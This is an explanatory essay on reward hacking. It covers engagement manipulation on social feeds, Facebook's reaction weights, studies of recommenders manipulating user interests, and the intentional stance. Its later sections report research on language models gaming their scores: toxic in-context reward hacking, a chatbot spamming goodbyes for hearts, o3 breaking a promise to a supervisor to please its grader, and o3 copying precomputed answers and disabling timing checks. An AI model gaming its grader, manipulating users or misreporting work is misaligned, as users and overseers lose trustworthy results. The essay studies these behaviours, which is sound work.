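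Instagram has shut down groups with hundreds of thousands of members. On LinkedIn, where people call these groups engagement pods, users were submitting thousands of posts a day to them, according to data Social Media Today received. LinkedIn has since begun acting against pods and automated commenting tools. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day, but that figure doesn't show how many get through.

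Other publishers buy engagement. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) traces this market to ranking systems that treat popularity as a sign of quality, which makes likes and followers worth paying for. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on Telegram, found mentions of 4,051 websites selling engagement on 51 platforms.

X's formula uses predictions rather than counts, so a thousand bought likes from fake accounts help a post only if they change those predictions or an earlier step in the selection. Bought likes work immediately where a platform or an advertiser rewards the raw count.

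Likes from fake accounts are input tampering for the same reason that blocks from a botnet are. Reciprocal comments are closer to a gap in the metric, because real people write them and the platform counts them correctly, but they no longer indicate interest. Similarly, a 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule bans buying and selling fake indicators of influence but does not directly cover groups that trade real comments.

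### Language models that write for engagement

A language model can search for engaging posts much faster than a person can. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model write a post, receive feedback on its engagement, and revise it to get more. Over repeated rounds, the posts became more engaging and more toxic.

The model's weights did not change during this process. Its prompt contained its earlier posts and their results, which it used to generate the next post. Pan and his colleagues call this in-context reward hacking. A developer who tested the model on single posts could miss it, because the toxicity built up through feedback on earlier posts.

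Toxicity doesn't always bring engagement, however. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are all language-model agents. Agents that posted toxic messages got somewhat more engagement than the others, but for 80 percent of them, toxic posts did slightly worse than their other posts. For the remaining 20 percent, toxic posts did far better. A model that learns from its own results could therefore become more or less toxic, depending on its audience.

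El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win an audience while instructing them to stay truthful. For each of 1,024 news articles, the model wrote two competing social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty users with different personal backgrounds, who gave their opinions and chose between the posts. One method then trained the model on the post that most users preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the users' opinions.

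After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the original model's in 57.5 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would be a tie. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. El and Zou report this as a 188.6 percent increase, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than the change in a test set of 1,024 articles, from about 17 posts with disinformation to 49. Some of the errors were small. One post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, put the death toll at 80, when the article gave it as at least 78.

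Llama's posts also became more popular, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with simulated users described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. Engagement rose in all eight combinations of the two models, two training methods and two audiences, but disinformation rose in only three, all involving Qwen. The experiment shows that training for engagement can produce disinformation even when the instructions forbid it, but the effect depended on the model and the audience.

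The simulated users also differ from real readers in that they had only the posts to judge by, whereas a real reader may know that a number is wrong and distrust the account afterwards. El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. The result with simulated customers was similar, but this test concerned sales, and nobody tested the social media posts on people. El and Zou leave training on real people's reactions to future work.

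In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), participants engaged slightly more with donation appeals written by a language model than with those written by people. The model's advantage didn't depend on a toxic subject, but the result is weak evidence of what training a model for engagement would do.

Better evidence on that point comes from Meta's chatbot, though a chatbot reply is not a post in a feed. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a reply. They built a reward model that predicted the chance of a heart, then trained the chatbot on a mixture of this prediction, helpfulness and safety. They tested different versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

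The version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them. It also began saying goodbye too often, sometimes in every reply, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. People leave about one heart per thousand replies, so the gain was roughly 280 hearts per million replies, while replies containing "bye" rose by about 20,800 per million, from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. A version with a third of the weight on hearts gained 9.7 percent more of them, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes.

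Anyone reading the chatbot's conversations could see that something was wrong with its goodbyes, but a reader of the post about Quetta would have had to look up the article to notice the changed death toll.

### Changing the code in reply

A feed's operator keeps changing the scoring code in response to publishers, who then adapt to the new version. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the lagoon stayed the same however long the boat circled in it. Many publishers also look for ways to raise their scores at the same time, and they can copy whatever seems to work for others.

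Publishers and coordinated accounts don't need to understand a feed's code to exploit its scores. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes a competition in which people ran automated accounts on a simulated social network. Some started with subtle persuasion but switched to mass spamming because it earned more engagement points. They only had to see which behaviour scored well, much as an evolving population of programs is selected by score alone.

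Published code can speed this up. After each release, Mick tells other X users which kinds of post gain or lose points. When Twitter first released its weights in 2023, Arvind Narayanan acknowledged the risk of gaming in a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He did not think the risk justified secrecy, since a platform can detect manipulation and adjust its ranking, but he added that Twitter would find this harder after letting so many engineers go.

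A change to the scoring code can also create a new way to exploit it. In July 2026 X began giving more visibility to posts from people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, its head of product, reported 3.15 percent more replies and 1.8 percent more original posts, according to Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back*. The same week, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase asked people to like a post "to put crypto twitter back on your feed", and more than 4,000 did. The change also makes it more valuable to follow people just to be followed back, which *The Production and Consumption of Social Media* (2021) calls attention bartering.

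Closing one loophole can make another more useful. Mick found a rule in X's code, not yet switched on, that would penalize posts with more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. It would cut a post's score by 70 percent for viewers who don't follow the account. A post with 100 reposts and 1,000 likes would exceed the limit, but 429 bought likes would bring it back under if X counted them. A hostile group could also use a penalty against somebody else's posts if it finds a way to trigger it, as happened with Twitter's reputation score.

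A patch to a feed, unlike a patch to a boat race, can hurt people who did nothing wrong. X at first automatically labeled replies in some ordinary conversations as spam. It has since exempted people answering a reply to their own post, although a week earlier its own test made no exception for such exchanges.

The lasting repairs to games removed the source of the unwanted points, and X has tried something similar with stolen videos. Large accounts were automatically re-uploading videos from smaller ones to collect a share of X's revenue. Mint's *Elon Musk's X overhauls creator payouts, demonetizes stolen viral videos* reports that X now credits all of a copy's views to the original creator. The copying account earns nothing from a copy that X recognises, but it can still profit by altering a video enough to escape detection.

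Some platforms can't control bot spam. Fortune (2026) reports that the link-sharing site Digg shut down its app and laid off staff in March 2026. Digg's chief executive said the company needed time to deal with the spam, which had got out of control.

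## Whether an engagement-driven feed is itself reward hacking

People exploit a feed from outside when they buy likes or coordinate blocks. A broader argument is that a feed ranked by engagement is itself reward hacking, even when every post and click is genuine. This argument has three premises.

1. The feed maximises predicted engagement.
2. The intended goal is something else, such as showing people posts they value.
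3. Raising engagement lowers that value.

If all three hold, the feed is a case of reward hacking through a gap in the metric. The argument is fairly strong for Facebook's feed after 2018 and for political posts on Twitter, but much weaker as a claim about all feeds and all kinds of post.

### How close feeds come to maximising engagement

Ranking by predicted engagement favours posts that attract engagement. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts in X's ranked feed and the first 100 in its chronological feed for each of several hundred users. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed, probably in part because posts in the chronological feed were newer and had had less time to collect likes. But moving users from the chronological feed to the ranked one also raised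 a combined measure of their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations.

However, a feed can produce high engagement without maximising it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Its 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged, added or replaced posts, except in a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. On average, the alternatives cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking was not maximising the time participants spent there.

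The researchers don't know why this happened. Stafford speculates in *Another algorithm is possible* that X had become so infuriating that participants found the alternatives a relief. X's formula may also be a factor, because it adds up predicted actions, such as replies, and a feed can maximise that sum without maximising the time users spend on it. The first premise is therefore safe only if "engagement" means the recorded score.

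### A failed metric or a conflict of interest

A company that sells advertising may simply want people to keep using its product. Its feed is then working as the company intended, like a slot machine that keeps people playing. If a user regrets an evening of scrolling, their interests conflict with the company's.

This objection is decisive for any feed whose owner wants only engagement, but it fails if a company stated a different goal, chose a metric for it, and missed the goal. Facebook did so in 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change to the News Feed intended to make people interact more with posts from friends and family, and less with content from businesses, brands and the media. According to CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021), one of his reasons was research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for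 people's well-being.

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions". It put more emphasis on comments, replies to comments and replies to reshared posts. The formula also counted the emoji reactions that Facebook had added beside the like button. Using internal documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported how much these reactions were worth:

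| Period | Love or sad reaction | Angry reaction |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| From 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| From September 2020 | 2 likes | 0 |

In Facebook's formula, a reply to a post could count for as much as 30 likes. As on X, the formula didn't separate approval from disapproval. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show they disliked something, although Facebook's system would then show them more of it.

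In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive content was going viral. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe his example, a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If each comment was worth 15 likes, a value Facebook used until 2020, the comments counted as much as 240,000 likes. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed.

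Facebook's researchers found that political parties were turning to outrage too. Staff warned that the change was making the platform an angrier place, the opposite of its intended effect, according to Political Wire's *Memos show how Facebook rewarded outrage and toxicity* (2021). In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

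Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Washington Post's headline and opening focused on anger, although Facebook gave all five new reactions the same extra weight. Anger was also the rarest reaction. A 2020 document gives weekly totals of 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. If each angry or love reaction counted as five likes, the angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 percent of the combined weight of these three.

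But a feed ranks individual posts, so the site-wide total can be misleading. With a weight of 5, a post expected to get 30 angry reactions scores 150 and beats one expected to get 100 likes, while with a weight of zero it scores nothing. The best evidence that this mattered is what happened when Facebook removed the weight. Its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the reductions were, but the result is hard to explain as a conflict of interest, because the weight had made the feed worse without measurably increasing activity.

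Facebook had commercial motives. In 2017 it was worried that people were posting and talking less, and it expected posts with many reactions to keep them engaged. It also knew about the problem well before it acted. In July 2019 a proposal circulated to reduce the weights of the reactions most common on toxic posts, but the company dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. A gap in the metric explains how the problem began, but the decisions of managers who had seen the evidence better explain why it lasted another year.

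Facebook's code also had something closer to a bug, because it set no upper limit on a post's score. The system could halve the score of a post it classified as harmful, which was normally enough to move the post far down the feed. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered the missing limit and found that a few scores reached a billion, high enough to put a post at the top even when halved.

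### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the third premise with 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

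The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents.

But participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. The preference reversed only for political tweets, where they rated the ranked selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. These results support the third premise for political tweets but contradict it for the feed as a whole.

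The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Their answers are also only a proxy for value, since someone may say they want fewer angry tweets because that seems the respectable answer.

Later work on X suggests that replies are a particular weakness of its ranking. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users who filled in a questionnaire about their values. Posts from the accounts they followed tended to match those values, but the posts X's ranking promoted tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but the posts people replied to showed the clearest mismatch with their values. The study was observational, so it can't establish how much of the conflict the replies caused.

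*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a 2025 study, let people rank the posts in their feeds by values they chose. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the order in the engagement feed. So a platform that raises engagement is ignoring its users' values, but not necessarily working against them.

### Experiments on real feeds

Ratings of single tweets can't show what a feed does to people over weeks or months. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

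Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment suggests one reason. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed, views on policies and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

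The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and users generally keep following such accounts after turning the ranking off. An experiment that only removes the ranking could therefore miss effects the ranking has already had. The comparison is imperfect because participants had chosen their original feeds, and people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to the same posts.

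The ranked feed raised engagement, but neither switch had a significant effect on well-being. This result is more relevant to the third premise than the shift in political opinion, which is not in itself a loss of value to the user.

Experiments that targeted particular kinds of content did slightly change how people felt about their political opponents. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Feelings towards the other party shifted by two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment by Stray and colleagues narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points, but had no detectable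 effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, provides some evidence that engagement ranking makes a feed less enjoyable. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the eight-week study, conducted around the 2024 US election. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, or a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to extreme and very frequent posters.

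Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. The researchers designed this engagement feed themselves, so it may differ from a large platform's. Bluesky's users also lean left.

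Moving away from engagement can also give people posts they value less. The five alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested made people's reports of their time on the platforms slightly worse on average, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two rankings, one that added news and one that replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes.

The label "reward hacking" therefore fits a feed only if its owner wanted more than attention and the metric promoted posts that defeat that wider purpose. Facebook's weighting of angry reactions meets both conditions. For a feed of mostly jokes and holiday photographs, engagement may be quite a good proxy for what its owner wants.

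### Why people click on posts they do not value

Economists often treat a person's choices as evidence of what the person wants. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a model in which this inference fails, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends that model to people who try to steer a recommender.

The model divides a person's decisions between a deliberate process, "system 2", which decides whether to start a session, and an impulsive one, "system 1", which decides how long to continue. In the simplest version, system 1 stops after each item with probability α, so the average session lasts 1/α items. The platform gains from longer sessions, but the benefit to the user is a separate quantity and may be larger for content that leads to shorter ones.

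One of Shirali's examples is a person who opens a music app while working. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose that α is 0.05 for the singer and 0.2 for calm music. She then listens to an average of 20 songs if the app plays the singer, and 5 if it plays calm music. An app that maximises listening will choose the singer, even if the calm music is worth more to her.

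She can resist by sometimes refusing to start. If she accepts the singer with probability f and always accepts calm music, the app expects 20 × f songs from the singer and 5 from calm music. It does better with calm music only if

20 × f < 5,

so she has to turn the singer down more than three times out of four. Each refusal costs her something, because she would have enjoyed the songs a little, and the benefit comes only later. Shirali proves that there is a critical planning horizon. People who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while people who don't will keep getting what the algorithm prefers.

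The required horizon becomes much shorter if users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no other benefit. A "not interested" button might be one such signal. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the algorithm responds optimally to its users' strategies, so it explains how clicks and considered preferences can differ, but not how often they do.

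People seem to be aware of the difference between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished the two.

### User tampering

In Shirali's model, a person's interests stay the same throughout a session. A recommender that plans ahead might also raise its score by changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, represent this possibility as a chain of causes:

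recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward.

A recommender has data on users' clicks but cannot observe their interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics, so hidden interests affect future rewards. Since reading articles can change a person's interests, a system that maximises long-term reward may have an incentive to change them.

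Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish the possibility of user tampering from actual tampering. User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender could increase its expected reward by influencing the user's interests. The recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect interests.

They also argue that user tampering is not reward tampering, because the code that turns clicks into reward stays the same and the user is part of the recommender's environment. In the notation f(o(s)), the recommender changes s, the state of the world, but not f or o. On that view, user tampering exploits a gap in the metric, which gives full credit for a click no matter how the interest behind it arose. But if the designers meant clicks to measure how well the feed serves the interests people already have,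 the user is also part of the measuring instrument, and changing the user looks more like input tampering.

To see whether a learning program would find this strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. It worked as follows.

1. In each episode, the recommender showed one simulated user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source.
2. Each user had a separate chance of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, started at 40 percent for the left-wing source and 10 percent for each of the others.
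3. Whenever a user saw an article from the opposing side, the chance of clicking on articles from their own side went up, to a maximum of 75 percent.
4. The recommender earned one point per click and learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action. The researchers chose a simple version that provably converges on the best policy.

An invented example shows how tampering can increase clicks. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles gets an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.1. Showing seven right-wing articles first raises that chance to the 75 percent limit, but those seven get only 0.7 clicks on average. The other 23 articles, all left-wing, get 17.25, for a total of about 18.

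The trained recommender did much the same thing. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. It then showed mainly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the episode, and mainly left-wing ones for the rest. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not tamper with centrist users, whose interests it could not shift in a way that raised its reward. It behaved the same way with simulated users that were not in its training.

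Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a cruder recommender that chose the first ten articles at random and then stayed with whichever source had the best record. Its total reward was nearly as high as the tampering recommender's, although its random phase would have included some polarising articles by chance. The researchers see this as a reason for concern, because training repeatedly led to the manipulative policy despite its small advantage over a less manipulative one.

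The simulation shows that a standard learning method can discover user tampering when the opportunity exists, but not whether real users offer that opportunity, because the researchers programmed the polarising effect into the simulated users. They based this effect on earlier research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. However, when Stray and colleagues added news from ideologically diverse sources to real people's feeds, polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations. The simulated strategy might have made a recommender's later recommendations to those people less successful.

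The argument also applies more directly to long-horizon systems such as Kuaishou's than to one-step ranking like X's published formula.

Evidence from deployed systems supports part of the causal chain. Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's ranking changed which accounts people followed, which in turn changed what later appeared in their feeds. They did not show that X selected posts because of that later effect. To show that, researchers would need to compare the live system with one trained as if recommendations could not change people, and they would probably need the platform's cooperation.

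One proposed safeguard is to estimate a user's interests at the start and reward the recommender for the engagement those original interests would predict. The recommender then could not increase its reward by changing them. But a person who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this problem unsolved, because the designer has to distinguish natural changes of interest from those the recommender induced.

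### Surveys, new weights and approval across divides

Platforms can also try to measure something closer to value, most directly by asking people. Milli and colleagues had each participant rate roughly 20 tweets, then built a new feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking, and it made readers happier than Twitter's did.

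The reduction in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, which was an unwelcome side effect. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had chosen at random among tweets with the same rating. In a second version, they broke these ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content and did not increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Both versions had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so neither result shows what a platform could do with thousands.

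Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so a platform has to train a model to predict them, and publishers can learn what that model scores highly. A coordinated group could also answer surveys dishonestly. A few hundred false answers might have more influence than the same number of false likes, because there are fewer honest answers to outweigh them. Even a deliberate sign of approval can be a poor target. Meta, for example, found that its chatbot had learned to say goodbye to get heart reactions from users.

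Changing the weights requires no new data. Facebook improved its feed by setting the angry reaction's weight to zero, and X says it had similar success with replies. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and he said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code raises that weight from 5 to 20, so he may have meant an addition of 15. X has not released data that would let outsiders check the size of the effect.

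Every positive weight also gives publishers a reason to ask users for the action it rewards. Until 2020, a Facebook comment consisting only of "yes" or a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Facebook then stopped counting single-character comments, but a two-word comment takes hardly any more effort to write.

Bridging promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Stray and colleagues tested several versions. One promoted posts that automated classifiers judged to show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, but it had no statistically significant effect on polarisation. A second version also demoted insults and moral outrage, and it reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's experience. The difference between the two versions' effects was too small to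 show that the demotions caused the reduction.

A third version, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. It had no significant effect on polarisation and was the only one of the five alternatives that reduced time on X. Bridging can also distort people's picture of what others think. In simulated feeds, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that a bridging algorithm reduced moral and emotional political content but led participants to underestimate how common some of it was.

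The possible exploits depend on how a platform measures approval. If a language model judges posts, a publisher can test drafts on a similar model and post the one that scores best. If the platform counts real votes, as X does for Community Notes (users' corrections to misleading posts), a group could run accounts that vote like its opponents for a while, then use them to approve its own material.

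The experiment by Stray and colleagues could not test for this kind of gaming, because publishers had no reason to adapt to rankings that only a few thousand people saw. The researchers expect that if large platforms adopted such rankings, journalists and politicians would write more constructively to reach an audience. The rankings would also reward anyone who learned to write posts that the classifier wrongly scores as constructive.

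## Why the resulting behaviour looks senseless

The boat in CoastRunners outscored human players by circling a lagoon while on fire. Its behaviour looks senseless because the people watching judge it by a different standard from the one used to train it.

1. Observers judge behaviour by the purpose they attribute to it.
2. An optimiser shapes behaviour only by its recorded score.
3. Where the score and the purpose come apart, nothing keeps the behaviour in line with the purpose.

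People readily attribute purposes to what they see. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even simple patterns of motion can give the impression of a living thing with goals. A boat on a racecourse is a much stronger cue, so we assume it is trying to race and see its behaviour as failure.

The third premise also explains the details. The fires did not lower the boat's score enough to matter, so training did not eliminate them, even though they look alarming to a person. The Q*bert network's hops may look aimless for a similar reason, if it kept earning points wherever it landed.

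### Predicting the boat

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways of predicting what a machine will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical condition and the laws of nature, for example to predict that an unplugged computer won't respond. From the *design stance*, we assume each part does its job, so we expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin. From the *intentional stance*, we attribute goals and information to the machine and predict that it will do whatever is most rational given them.

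Dennett's main example was a chess computer. The best ones were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent could predict their moves better by asking what a good player would do.

If we take the intentional stance and attribute to the boat the goal of finishing the race, we predict that it will head for the finish line, but it never does. Dennett observes that when such a prediction fails, people usually revise their assumptions about what the other party knows or wants before they question its rationality. So we can change the goal we attribute to the boat from finishing the race to collecting points. Since the targets reappear and finishing earns nothing directly, it is then rational to find a good cluster of targets and stay there.

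None of this requires the boat to have real desires. Dennett considered adopting the intentional stance a practical decision, and he thought the chess computer's moves justified it whatever we call the machine's internal states.

But we can make any behaviour look rational if we choose a goal to fit it. "The boat wants to go in circles" predicts the circling perfectly but doesn't explain it. "Collect points" is a better explanation because it comes from the game's rules and makes further predictions, such as that a boat trained on a version where targets don't reappear should leave the lagoon. A similar prediction held for Sims's simulated creatures, which stopped evolving to fall over once falling earned nothing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a formal measure, based on Dennett's idea, that rates a supposed goal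 by how well it predicts behaviour, though it warns that behavioural measures have weaknesses.

The intentional stance is harder to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess what an animal is after, such as food or safety, but are often unsure of a language model's goals and beliefs. We know how CoastRunners awards points, but a language model has been trained on many different scores, and an outsider may not know any of them.

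### Whether an agent wants its score

A boat that acts as if it wants points may not want them. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that care mainly about reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

In Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing trash and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise trash and put it away. The robot may later work out that the button produces the reward. But training has not strengthened any tendency to seek reward as such, so the robot has no particular reason to press the button itself.

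Turner disputes the argument that selecting agents for high reward should produce agents that want it, because evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making this their goal. Selection also can't separate things that always occur together. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training favours "reach the red object" as strongly as "get reward".

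Not everyone accepts Turner's conclusion. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some algorithms provably converge on the most rewarding policy if they explore enough. Turner replies that a real-world agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. This reply is weaker for games, where an agent can crash any number of times.

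The explanation of the boat's behaviour doesn't depend on who is right, because its second premise is about the training process, not the boat's motives. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a state that an agent steers towards from a metric that measures its success. Points were the boat's success metric, but the boat may have had only a habit of turning when the screen looked a certain way. If its network received only the screen image as input, the boat would presumably have kept circling after someone switched off the rewards.

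Language models sometimes show habits that earn no reward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which agents often assumed that the answers to some programming-contest questions were available and wrote code to read them, although there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour. If so, the search looks pointless because the agents learned it on other tasks, where it worked.

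### A model that sides with its grader

Unlike Turner's robot, a language model has been trained on text about rewards and grading before its reinforcement learning begins. This later training could therefore strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner acknowledges that starting from a language model changes the situation, but does not analyse how.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what their developers want or what they believe their grader, or scoring code, rewards. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers gave models false beliefs under which the two called for different behaviour.

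1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. These said that OpenAI's grader rewards one behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each showed the behaviour.

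The result is a gap:

rate when the grader rewards the behaviour and leadership opposes it − rate when leadership wants it and the grader rewards the opposite.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the developers'. The documents had to mention both because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may infer that its developers share them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the work. It broke the promise at these rates:

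| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9 percent is the more informative figure because the late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents. Once the model believed the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its promise, even though the same documents said leadership wanted the task finished.

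The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, whether it was set against OpenAI's leadership, users or an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the other parties were set against each other. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In one test of programming style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

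This is good evidence that a model can come to act on its beliefs about the scorer. However, the finding about o3 comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The study also doesn't show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise both completed the task and pleased the grader, and a model might please a grader to serve some other goal.

A model that follows a grader instead of the user can look as senseless as a game-playing agent that circles a lagoon instead of finishing a boat race. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader would reward even numbers. The model deliberately disregarded the user's request. Someone who couldn't see the attached data might think the model couldn't tell odd numbers from even ones.

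### Knowing what the designer meant

Another explanation is that the agent controlling the boat lacked common sense. OpenAI hoped that experience of many similar games might provide it. METR similarly says that the CoastRunners agent could not have known it was reward hacking, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played.

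Modern language models can often say what a user wants and still exploit the score, so common sense alone doesn't prevent this behaviour. In one of METR's tasks, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step needed to measure the real running time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

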